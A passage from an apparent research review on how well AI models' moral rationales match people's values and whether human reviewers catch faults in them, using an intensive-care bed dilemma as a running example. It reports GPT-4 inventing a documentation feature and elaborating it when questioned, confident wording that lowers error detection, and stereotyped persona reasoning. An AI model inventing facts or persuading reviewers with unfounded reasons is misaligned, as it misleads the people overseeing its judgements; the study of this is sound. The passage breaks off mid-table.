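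The researchers used a version of Kaleido, the model from *Value Kaleidoscope*, to extract values from all the rationales. It produced 3,783 different expressions, which clustering and five human annotators reduced to 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the value mentions in the models' rationales but 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

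Nine of the top ten values were the same for models and people, so the models mostly cited values that people care about. But the models cited them far more often than people did, and cited others, such as child welfare and communication, less. The models' verdicts were also too uniform. Where people split almost evenly, models often kept giving the same answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

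This comparison is between many answers from one model and single answers from many people. Each commenter might be as narrow as the model if asked 32 times, so the result shows how well a model represents a group but is little evidence of whether it could represent one person. The extraction may also exaggerate the gap, because Kaleido learned from text that GPT-4 wrote and may find standard values more easily in a model's tidy prose than in a Reddit comment.

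The narrowness probably doesn't come from ignorance of the other values. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models list the considerations in 100 dilemmas, chosen because philosophers seemed likely to have the most to add to them. The models listed 5,748 points that the philosophers didn't, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers listed. Russo and colleagues had asked for a concise explanation, which encourages models to give the usual reasons. A committee could get a wider range of reasons by asking for a list, but the list wouldn't show which ones matter to the teacher.

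### Conditioning the model on a value profile

Russo and colleagues tried to widen the models' range by giving them value profiles drawn from people's rationales. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. Compute how often each value *v* appears in the human rationales. This gives an overall distribution, *G*₀.
2. For each topic *t*, such as family or work, fit a distribution *G_t* ~ Dirichlet(*αG*₀). The parameter *α*, here 10, controls how closely each topic follows the overall pattern.
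3. For each simulated judgement, draw a profile from *G_t*, for example three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Instruct the model to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile and to explain its verdict.

For the intensive-care bed, one run might draw justice (0.5), stability (0.3) and responsibility (0.2), and the next might draw compassion, family and safety. The variety comes from the profiles, so the model no longer has to produce it.

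With the profiles, the share of model runs that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the share of people who did by an average of 8 percentage points, down from 22 without them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The profiles also reduced the gap between models and people in how often they mentioned the ten most common values by about two-thirds, with these values making up 51.3% of the models' mentions.

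The change in the verdicts is more informative than the change in the rationales. A model given a list of values and told to use them will naturally mention them, but the profiles don't contain any verdicts. The specific values seem to matter, since profiles drawn in the same way from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement. If any random variation helped on dilemmas where people split evenly, those profiles should have helped too. A remaining doubt is that the profiles came from the same collection of rationales that the models then had to match, and a hospital has no such collection about beds.

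A profile drawn at random also doesn't describe a real person, so this remedy can make a simulated crowd more realistic without making the simulated teacher more like the real one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested profiles of real individuals, multiplying importance by relevance, as described earlier, to choose two values for each request. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of 152 Americans and had GPT-4o-mini rate the values in its advice. The table shows how closely the ranking of values in the advice matched that in the person's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

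| What the model had | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| The selected values | 0.37 |
| The selected values, plus training on each value | 0.52 |

Demographic details made practically no difference. The selected values did better than the full profile, so telling the model which values bear on the case seems to help. But human readers noticed much less of a change. When 51 people rated how strongly the advice expressed the selected values, the average rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

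The match was worst for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's cautious, considerate defaults. If so, a persona of an ambitious surgeon would be less accurate than one of a kindly nurse, and the error would make the surgeon sound nicer. The study also measured only which values the advice expressed, and did not ask the 152 people what reasons they would have given.

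A person's past judgements may be a better source than a profile or demographic details. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compared how well each predicts a person's ratings. Past ratings contained the most useful information, followed by written value profiles and then demographics. A model had condensed the profiles from past ratings, and they kept more than 70% of the useful information. A reviewer can also read and correct a profile far more easily than a list of past ratings.

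### Demographic personas

Many personas nevertheless consist of demographic details, the least informative of these sources. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how such personas affect a model's reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B labelled 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and listed the words that led to each label. Each model did this without a persona and with 21 single-attribute personas, such as "Muslim" or "15-year-old".

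With Mistral, 11 of the 21 personas brought the labels significantly closer to those of human annotators, but with Qwen, 16 made them significantly worse. No persona, including those that improved the labels, significantly improved the match between the words that a model listed as its reasons and the words that people had marked, and several made it worse.

The successful personas seem to have improved the labels by correcting a general bias, and probably not by reproducing how a member of the group would see a post. All three models were too quick to label posts harmful, and did so less with the successful personas. The most successful personas were much the same whether a post was about gender, race or religion, and they included "white", "atheist" and "not lonely", traits that have little to do with that bias.

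One post mocked white South Africans for looking "corporate" in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled it hate speech when its persona had higher education and merely offensive when its persona had no formal education. In the second case, its reasoning began with a plan for a "raw, simple worldview" and continued in ungrammatical English. The plan shows the reviewer that the model is performing a stereotype, which a reader who saw only the finished rationale might take for an authentic voice.

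Yang and colleagues compared personas with real groups, using sentences from film reviews and commonsense questions that annotators from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, had already marked. Giving the model a persona from the matching group did not significantly improve its labels or the words it marked. This is a weaker test for value judgements, because a group's values have little effect on whether its members judge a film review to be positive.

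*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses questions on which groups can differ more. It tests 23 open models against real annotators' five-point ratings of how polite an email is, how intimate a tweet is and how offensive a Reddit comment is. The study covers ratings, not reasons, but it shows most clearly whom demographic personas misrepresent.

For each text, they compared the model's distribution of ratings, *p*, with the group's, *q*:

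*s* = 1 − EMD(*p*, *q*) / 4.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If every rating is one step too high, *s* is 0.75. A persona's effect is the change in *s* when the prompt names the group.

In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, personas on average helped slightly for white people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, but made results worse for Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where asking a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered *s* by 0.074. Asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered *s* by 0.087, which is like moving a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

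The next table shows why. It gives each group's average offensiveness rating relative to all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

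Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models rated them as noticeably more offensive when answering as women. The models also exaggerated a real difference in Black annotators' ratings. Models without instruction tuning showed no such split, and their match with the human ratings improved for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the problem.

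A committee is most likely to want a simulated member for a group it lacks. If the default model represents that group better than a persona does, any rationale the persona gave would be justifying a view the group doesn't hold.

### Justifications in the model's own words

Fixed lists and marked words can't show whether a full justification sounds like a person with a stake in the matter. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared justifications from 29 tests in which companies asked people which of several designs they preferred and why. Choosing the better design is also a value judgement, though less weighty than deciding who should get the bed.

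The tests had 2,073 participants and 78 tasks. GPT-4.1 received the same designs and a description of the participants, and its favourite matched theirs in 53% of the tasks. GPT-5.2's favourite matched in 65%, but its overall pattern of choices was not significantly closer to people's. The justifications differed from people's whether or not the choices matched.

People tended to cite a specific difference between the designs or a personal feeling, such as not wanting to share some piece of information, whereas the models cited general qualities such as clarity. The simulated answers sometimes included praise for a button that was identical in every design, and none expressed dislike of all the options. Real and simulated answers scored about 0.70 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, while simulated answers produced with different settings scored about 0.9 with each other.

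Detailed personas produced much the same choices as featureless ones. Simulating one participant at a time produced choices that differed significantly from people's in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% for a batch of answers from the whole audience. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate an individual committee member.

Kuric and colleagues all belong to the research arm of UXtweak, which provides a platform that companies use to run these tests with real people. The tests are confidential, so outsiders can't check how the researchers interpreted the justifications.

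Generic simulated reasons might not matter if they still relate to judgements as people's real reasons do. Pandey and Jajoo (2026) found a way to test this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They asked 94 Indian women to rate how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, from 1 to 5, and to explain why. Language models coded each answer for seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the product's claims, and marked whether each reason counted for or against buying.

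A simple statistical model predicted the women's ratings with an average error of 0.86 when it had their backgrounds, their habits and the product details. Adding their reasons cut the error to 0.63. Part of that improvement may come from the women adjusting their reasons to fit ratings they had already given.

The researchers then had a model from the GPT-5 family guess each woman's reasons from the same background information. They used its guesses as input for the same kind of prediction in 30 deliberately difficult cases.

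| Reasons supplied | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Simulated by the model | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than another person's reasons. The usual fault, which Pandey and Jajoo call "concept echoing", was that the model repeated the product's selling points as the woman's reasons. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation could give those ingredients as a reason to buy. The sample is small and the cases were deliberately hard, so the size of the error won't generalise. But the same fault could easily affect the bed case, where a description that stresses the order of arrival might lead every persona to base its argument on that order.

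### Simulating a person from past judgements and reasons

The more hopeful evidence comes from giving the model a person's real reasons instead of asking it to guess them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements comparing pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. They chose the reply they preferred or stayed neutral, then watched a replay of their own session and talked through their reasons.

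Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then received one to eight of a person's past judgements and predicted that person's choices on other pairs. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the model had | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Past judgements | 48.9 | 50.1 |
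| Past judgements and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Past judgements and a log of clicks and viewing times | 45.7 | 49.2 |

Including the reasons raised scores by 1.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight judgements and their reasons, performed best overall. It scored 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than when it was given no information about the person. Examples from a different annotator helped less than the person's own, so the models had learned something specific to that person.

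The simulations had modest success and did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most common answer. They did worst for people who often stayed neutral and people who often disagreed with their fellow annotators. The link with neutrality was especially strong for helpfulness, with a correlation of −0.89 between neutrality and accuracy.

On the roughly one-fifth of items where a person disagreed with the majority, the simulations were right 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness, barely better than guessing among three options. He and colleagues count this as a success, since predicting the majority view would always be wrong on these items.

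The models in this study used people's reasons but produced only choices, so nobody checked whether they could state a person's reasons for a new case. The study does support recording the teacher's reasons in the committee's minutes, along with the votes. A simulation could then work from those reasons instead of a model's guesses. It would still be least reliable when the teacher was about to disagree with everyone else, which is when the other members would most need to hear the teacher's reasons.

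## Can reviewers find the faults in an explanation?

When the retired teacher isn't there to say which reasons are wrong, the rest of the ethics committee has to find a rationale's faults by reading it. Suppose a model gives the intensive-care bed to the patient who arrived first, and its rationale has one of these faults:

- **Omission:** It never mentions that the younger patient's ambulance went to the wrong address.
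- **Contradiction:** It calls the order of arrival a matter of luck, then says the first patient earned the bed by coming early.
- **Invention:** It says both families agreed to go by the admission log.

A careful reader could spot the contradiction from the text alone, but would have to check the notes to catch the invention and think of a fact missing from the text to catch the omission.

Reviewers can miss a real fault or report one in a sound explanation, so a good test measures two rates. The detection rate is the share of faulty explanations in which reviewers report a fault, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound explanations in which they do. The detection rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who reported a fault in every explanation would have a perfect detection rate without helping anyone tell faulty explanations from sound ones.

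### Seven evaluators and GPT-4's value concerns

The most detailed study of people reviewing a model's reasons about values comes from software engineering. In *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 read the documentation of 1,200 Android and iOS APIs, which are sets of ready-made functions that programmers build into apps. GPT-4 looked for "value concerns", conditions that could lead an app to violate its users' values. In one example from the prompt, an API gives feedback through colour, which neglects equality for people with impaired sight.

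The prompt listed Schwartz's values and asked for up to three concerns per API. Each concern needed a justification that was factual (traceable to the documentation), plausible and specific.

Seven evaluators with experience in software development then reviewed the concerns, after training in Schwartz's theory. They read the documentation first and GPT-4's justification second, and the review went as follows:

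1. An evaluator who found the justification convincing accepted the concern.
2. An evaluator who didn't asked GPT-4 for a clarification, and could then accept the concern or remain undecided.
3. An evaluator who disagreed gave a reason, and GPT-4 replied. The debate ended when the evaluator came round, GPT-4 withdrew the concern, or neither gave way.

The evaluators endorsed 82% of the concerns, and about 44% of these agreements came only after a clarification or debate. They remained undecided about 13.9%. GPT-4 withdrew 1.3%, and disagreement persisted over 2.4%.

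Many of the concerns that evaluators endorsed failed later checks. GPT-4 rechecked the 364 endorsed concerns using value definitions and examples, and confirmed 309. Human raters then reassessed those 309 and accepted 229 (74%). The evaluators had therefore endorsed at least 80 concerns that later raters rejected. In the first round, the evaluators had rejected only about 17 concerns, including those GPT-4 dropped after they argued against them.

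In the final rating, 78% of the concerns that the evaluators had accepted at once were upheld, compared with 68% of those accepted after a clarification and the same share of those accepted after a debate. Mougouei and colleagues conclude that follow-up discussion made the evaluators easier to persuade, a worry that also arises with moral advice.

A simpler explanation is that evaluators asked for clarification when a concern already looked doubtful, so those concerns were probably weaker from the start. Nobody assigned concerns to discussion at random, and with only 309 of them, a ten-point gap is close to what chance could produce. The figures do support the conclusion that talking to GPT-4 was a poor way to resolve a doubt. In about a third of the cases where evaluators doubted a concern, discussed it with the model and then accepted it, later raters sided with the original doubt.

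The wording of the clarification prompt may have contributed. GPT-4 was told that the user was not convinced and was asked to clarify its justification, but not to check whether the justification was true. A committee member who doubts a rationale about the bed would probably do better to ask which line of the patient's notes supports it.

### An invented feature

One of the printed errors concerns LoginException, a piece of Java code that signals a failed login. The documentation calls it "the basic login exception" and doesn't mention handling personal data. GPT-4 wrote that the documentation describes a "manage user data" feature that exposes users' personal data.

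When an evaluator asked for a clarification, GPT-4 elaborated on the invented feature. It wrote that the feature lets an app access or share personal data, that mishandling could pass private information to third parties, and that this could tarnish the user's public image, which Schwartz's scheme lists under power. Each claim follows loosely from the one before, but the first has no basis.

The evaluator was not persuaded, and could refute GPT-4 by reading the documentation. The paper also prints a subtler error. The documentation for a networking library doesn't mention the environment, and GPT-4 treated this omission as a violation of environmental protection. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Mougouei and colleagues found that such stretched reasoning was hard to trace back to the documentation and had persuaded evaluators in other cases.

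Both examples come from disagreements that persisted, so they show faults that evaluators caught. The study includes no comparable examples of the 80 or more faults that evaluators missed.

The same distinction applies to the bed example. If a rationale falsely claims that both families agreed to go by the log, a doctor can find the error by asking them. The fault is harder to find in a rationale that says the hospital has no policy on ambulance errors and concludes that such errors don't matter, because the claim about the policy may well be true.

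### Raters who did not see the explanations

To remove GPT-4's influence, the researchers had two raters look for value concerns in 42 of the APIs without its explanations. The raters worked separately and then settled their differences with a mediator. They agreed on 21 concerns, which served as the standard for two measures:

precision = (GPT-4's concerns that the raters also found) / (all of GPT-4's concerns)

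recall = (GPT-4's concerns that the raters also found) / (all of the raters' concerns).

Precision was 68% and recall was 52%, so GPT-4 had missed about ten of the 21. Both figures may be too high because the raters, to save time, worked from a list of values that GPT-4's earlier findings had suggested for each API. They could add others, but the list would have drawn their attention to the concerns GPT-4 had already raised.

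Evaluators in the main review could accept, question or dispute a concern that GPT-4 had raised, but the procedure had no step for adding one it had missed. Given GPT-4's recall, they could have judged every concern correctly and still left about half of the problems unmentioned. In a test on 33 APIs, adding definitions and worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its precision from 62% to 70% but its recall only from 50% to 53%.

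The study has other limits. GPT-4 is several generations old. The seven evaluators were authors of the paper, as were the two raters who joined for the final rating. Four of the seven also rated in that round, though never a concern they had endorsed. The final raters' reported agreement is high (0.86, where 1 is complete agreement), but the researchers calculated it after the raters had discussed their differences, so it doesn't show how often they agreed independently.

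The 229 concerns that passed every check are also in some doubt. Six newer models, instructed to act as experienced app developers, rated them for factuality, plausibility and specificity. Four of the models, including GPT-5, gave average marks of just over 3 out of 5. A 3 for factuality means that a concern can be traced to the documentation only with some interpretation. Two small open models gave higher averages of about 3.8. Mougouei and colleagues say that these ratings are no substitute for developers' opinions, but the ratings don't suggest that the human review left only clear-cut cases.

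### Planted faults in moral reasoning

The software study can't give a true detection rate because nobody knew in advance which of GPT-4's concerns were faulty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting the faults themselves.

The 800 participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and each judged one case. Each saw a picture and a short description of an everyday situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers either left it sound or introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invention. Separately, they varied whether the verdict was right, meaning that it matched the majority of human judgements in the source dataset.

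Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table gives the percentage who said that it did.

| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |
| Invention | 51 | 78 |

When the verdict was right, more than two-thirds of participants failed to notice a missing step in the reasoning, and nearly half failed to notice a contradiction. A missing step also lowered agreement with the verdict only slightly, to an average of 5.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.86 when the reasoning was sound.

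Some of the omissions that participants missed may not be faults. Park and colleagues point out that participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. No sensible reviewer would object if a rationale about the bed didn't say that both patients want to live, but leaving out the ambulance could change the verdict. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of omission.

Omissions were also common in reasoning that nobody had tampered with. The researchers collected explanations from six models for 200 of the scenarios and had GPT-4 identify the faults. Omissions appeared in 36–42% of the explanations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while open models more often contradicted themselves or made things up. All six models are old, and newer ones may leave out less.

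Reviewers may not look for omissions unless asked. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), two reviewers checked the values that a classifier had assigned to 1,119 sentences from models' answers to clinical dilemmas. Each accepted the labels on about 85.5% of the sentences. Their instructions covered only the assigned labels, so the check could not show whether the classifier had missed a value.

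### Disliking the verdict and finding a fault

Participants in Park and colleagues' study reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong. The researchers interpret this to mean that people examine the reasoning less when they accept the verdict. Overall, agreement with the verdict correlated negatively with error detection (−0.29) and very strongly with trust in the system (0.82).

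The false alarms complicate this reading, because they rose as well, from 4% to 27%. Subtracting them from the detection rates gives a rough measure of how well people told faulty reasoning from sound:

| Fault | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 27 | 21 |
| Contradiction | 51 | 55 |
| Invention | 47 | 51 |

The two columns are nearly the same. Participants who saw a wrong verdict were hardly any better at spotting faults. They were mostly just more inclined to report a fault. Part of the 27% may be reasonable, since an argument for a conclusion most people reject could well contain a mistake that the researchers hadn't planted. But if participants had read more closely when they disliked the verdict, the second column should have been clearly higher.

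When the verdict was right, participants reported an error almost eight times as often for an omission as for sound reasoning (31% against 4%), but less than twice as often when it was wrong (48% against 27%). A committee member's objection to the reasoning is therefore better evidence of a fault if that member likes the verdict. Since the question of who should get the bed has no labelled correct answer, the chair might ask the members who favour the first arrival to look for faults in the case for that choice.

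### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They had GPT-4 add words such as "definitely" and "clearly" to some versions and "might" and "perhaps" to others, without changing the content. With a confident tone, the share of participants who reported an error fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict was right and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. A hedged tone made almost no difference (36.4% and 61.5%).

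The paper describes these figures as averages over the three kinds of fault, but they fit its other results only if they also include the sound reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The breakdown by type of fault is more convincing, because it shows that confident wording lowered detection of omissions by as much as ten points. Differences of this size are still uncertain, because there were only about 130 people for each combination of tone and verdict.

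Tone hardly affected how much participants said they trusted the system or agreed with it. By contrast, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study in which 68 people checked factual claims, found that expressions of certainty raised trust. The two results don't directly conflict, because people may well have firmer opinions about moral verdicts than about unfamiliar facts, and so depend less on how sure the model sounds.

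Models tend to sound certain, which is the riskier tone. In Park and colleagues' samples, 23–36% of explanations contained words that express certainty and only 4–9% contained hedges. A committee could easily have someone delete words such as "clearly" from a rationale before the members read it, but nobody has tested whether this would help.

### The layout of the reasoning

If faults are hard to see in a block of reasoning, a better layout might help, and the staged view depends on layout making this difference. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts of reasoning, all written by GPT-5. The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, and none involved value judgements. The 50 participants volunteered after announcements in university classes.

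The researchers planted one error in some of the explanations, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say there was none. At the end, they named the layout they preferred overall.

| Layout | False alarms (%) | Found the faulty step (%) | Preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked steps | 12.5 | 60.0 | 6 |
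| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7 | 95.5 | 22 |
| Most common of several attempts | 12.5 | 73.2 | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2 | 57.1 | 26 |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8 | 90.5 | 22 |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4 | 52.2 | 14 |

Participants were most accurate on both measures with plain step-by-step text, though slightly more people preferred the layout that began with a plan. With the plan, participants found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time. This might be because a plan gives readers two places to look for every error.

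Most of the percentages are based on only about 25 judgements, because each participant saw each layout once in this part of the study, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. The gap in false alarms between plain text and the series of smaller problems is about three people. The difference in how often participants found the faulty step is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The result counts against staged reasoning less than it first seems to, because plain step-by-step text is also a sequence of steps. Participants located errors nearly as well when the reasoning was laid out as a series of smaller problems, the layout most like the four stages in the bed example. They also chose this layout most often as the best for critical evaluation, but raised more false alarms with it than with any other. They agreed only weakly on which step mattered most in any layout, and their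 agreement was below average with the smaller problems (0.19, where 1 is complete agreement). Dividing up an argument about the bed may therefore make each part easier to check without showing the committee which part decides the matter.

Interactive layouts may help reviewers find more errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested 125 people on school mathematics, using explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants caught 85.6% of the errors when they could explore the reasoning as a graph, and 73.5% when they read it as ordinary text. Together with the results for plain text, this suggests that adding structure doesn't reliably help or hurt reviewers, so designers have to test each layout with the people who will use it.

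Neither study planted an omission, which dividing up the reasoning does little to reveal.

### Arguments on both sides

A model could counter omissions by arguing both for and against its own verdict, as Yun and colleagues proposed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this idea, but only on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, not on questions about values.

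The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, earning a bonus for every accurate judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. There were five groups of 25, and each saw something different alongside the answer:

- nothing
- the model's full reasoning trace
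- a summary of the trace by another model
- a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct
- post-hoc arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Accurate judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
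| Arguments for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

People who saw only arguments for the answer accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, the highest share of any group. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9%, the lowest share. That difference was statistically significant, as was the gain in accuracy from two-sided arguments over no explanation. The other six comparisons of accuracy and accepted wrong answers were not significant. With eight comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would reach significance by luck, so the advantage of two-sided arguments needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

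Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade without informing. Their figures for traces don't bear this out. Participants with a trace accepted wrong answers no more often than those with no explanation, and accepted right answers much more often. Their overall accuracy matched that of the two-sided group. By the paper's own main measure, "false trust", the group with no explanation did worst:

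false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

It was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with arguments for the answer, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. The choice between a trace and two-sided arguments seems to depend on whether it is worse to reject something right or to accept something wrong. People accepted more of what was right when they saw a trace, and were somewhat more careful about what was wrong when they saw two-sided arguments.

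People again did not prefer the explanations that served them best. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, without having worked out the answer itself. Users likewise rated GloVE's extracted rules as more useful than other rules that helped them predict equally well.

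### Both sides of a value judgement

Two-sided arguments may not work the same way for the bed. One of Palod and colleagues' examples is an integral that the model had solved correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but identifies none in the solution. A reader who notices this has a reason to accept the answer. The committee, however, would get good arguments for both patients and couldn't tell from their quality who should have the bed.

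The arguments could still help with omissions. A rationale for the first arrival can leave out the ambulance, but the argument against that verdict would almost certainly start with it. This only works if the model has the fact. If the ambulance error was missing from the description of the case, both sides would leave it out, and the result would look more complete than a one-sided rationale despite having the same gap.

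This would be simple to test. Researchers could take moral rationales with planted omissions, like those of Park and colleagues, show some reviewers one side of the argument and others both sides, and count how many in each group noticed the omissions. They would also need to count false alarms, since counterarguments might lead reviewers to find fault with everything.

### Trials with experts

Few trials have tested whether clinicians, ethicists or lawyers can find the faults in a model's moral reasons. The studies above relied on online workers, students, high-school graduates and, in the software study, researchers reviewing their own project. Studies involving experts have mostly measured something other than their ability to find faults.

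*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes closest to comparing experts with lay people. Physicians and lay participants rated models' explanations of answers to medical exam questions. The physicians distinguished more clearly between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the lay participants rated all the models' explanations about equally. Lay participants tended to find ChatGPT's explanations harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. This suggests that a doctor on the committee would notice differences in quality that the retired teacher would not, at least where the reasons are medical. However, the study did not plant faults for participants to find, and its questions were medical rather than moral.

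BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) describes how a medical ethicist gave OpenAI's o3 a test on professional dilemmas and, in an informal review, judged its reasons "generally sound". The model outscored most of the medical students and doctors who had taken the test, along with a small group of medico-legal advisers. In a follow-up, BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 got the maximum score of 22. The scores reflect the options that the models chose. If o3's reasons were sound, the ethicist was right to accept them, but the test doesn't show how many faulty reasons the same ethicist would have missed.

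Larger studies have collected suitable explanations from models but have not reviewed them in this way. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* put 60 dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each. The researchers recorded the models' reasons, but their main outcome was whether each model answered yes or no. Those reasons would be a good starting point for a trial in which ethicists look for faults.

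Researchers running such a trial would have to decide what counts as a fault. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, 12 physicians each answered 125 questions from a set that three models had written. Physicians gave the same answer as one another 55.9% of the time and the same answer as the models 57.9% of the time, while the models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. If two doctors disagree on nearly half of the questions, one doctor's objection to a model's verdict doesn't prove that the model was wrong. Researchers could fairly score ethicists on whether they notice that a rationale left out the ambulance or contradicted itself, but not on whether they notice that it gave fairness too little weight, because that question has no agreed correct answer.

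## Do explanations persuade whether or not they are sound?

Missing a fault in a rationale may not harm a committee member if the rationale didn't influence them. A member can also adopt a model's verdict without taking in the rationale. Suppose a member wants to assign the intensive-care bed by lottery, reads the fairness rationale, and then votes for the patient who arrived first. The rationale may have convinced them, so they now see for themselves that order of arrival favours neither patient in advance. Or they may have deferred to the model, treating its recommendation as itself a reason to agree.

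Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by advice from deferring to it, and point out that the two can mix. A member who was convinced can explain the vote to the younger patient's family, while one who deferred can only repeat the model's recommendation. The convinced member should also reconsider on learning that the ambulance went to the wrong address.

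Measuring opinions before and after the advice doesn't show whether people deferred to the source or were convinced by the reasons, because both produce the same change. To separate them, an experiment has to vary the source or the reasons and hold the rest of the advice fixed. If people defer to sources they trust, the same text should persuade less when it comes from a source they trust less. If the reasons convince them, a recommendation with good reasons should persuade more than the same recommendation with none.

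### The same advice from good and bad advisers

Landes and colleagues ran three studies with British adults recruited online. Their dilemmas were everyday choices between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side.

In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice answered at least 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In a dissertation, Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisers across four studies of moral advice.

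In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried the adviser for themselves. "AdviceAI" was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version about 70 points lower than the useful one on a 100-point scale. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered it again.

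The adviser's record made no significant difference to how much people changed their answers. In the paper's statistical model, selfish advice shifted answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been helpful or absurd. This is evidence against the idea that people were deferring to a source they trusted, but it doesn't show whether the reasons convinced them or they deferred to any advice that looked sensible.

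### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study was an attempt to settle this by varying only the reasons given for the recommendation. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and received selfish advice on the test dilemma.

| Support for the recommendation | Example from the laptop dilemma | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education | About 10 points more selfish |
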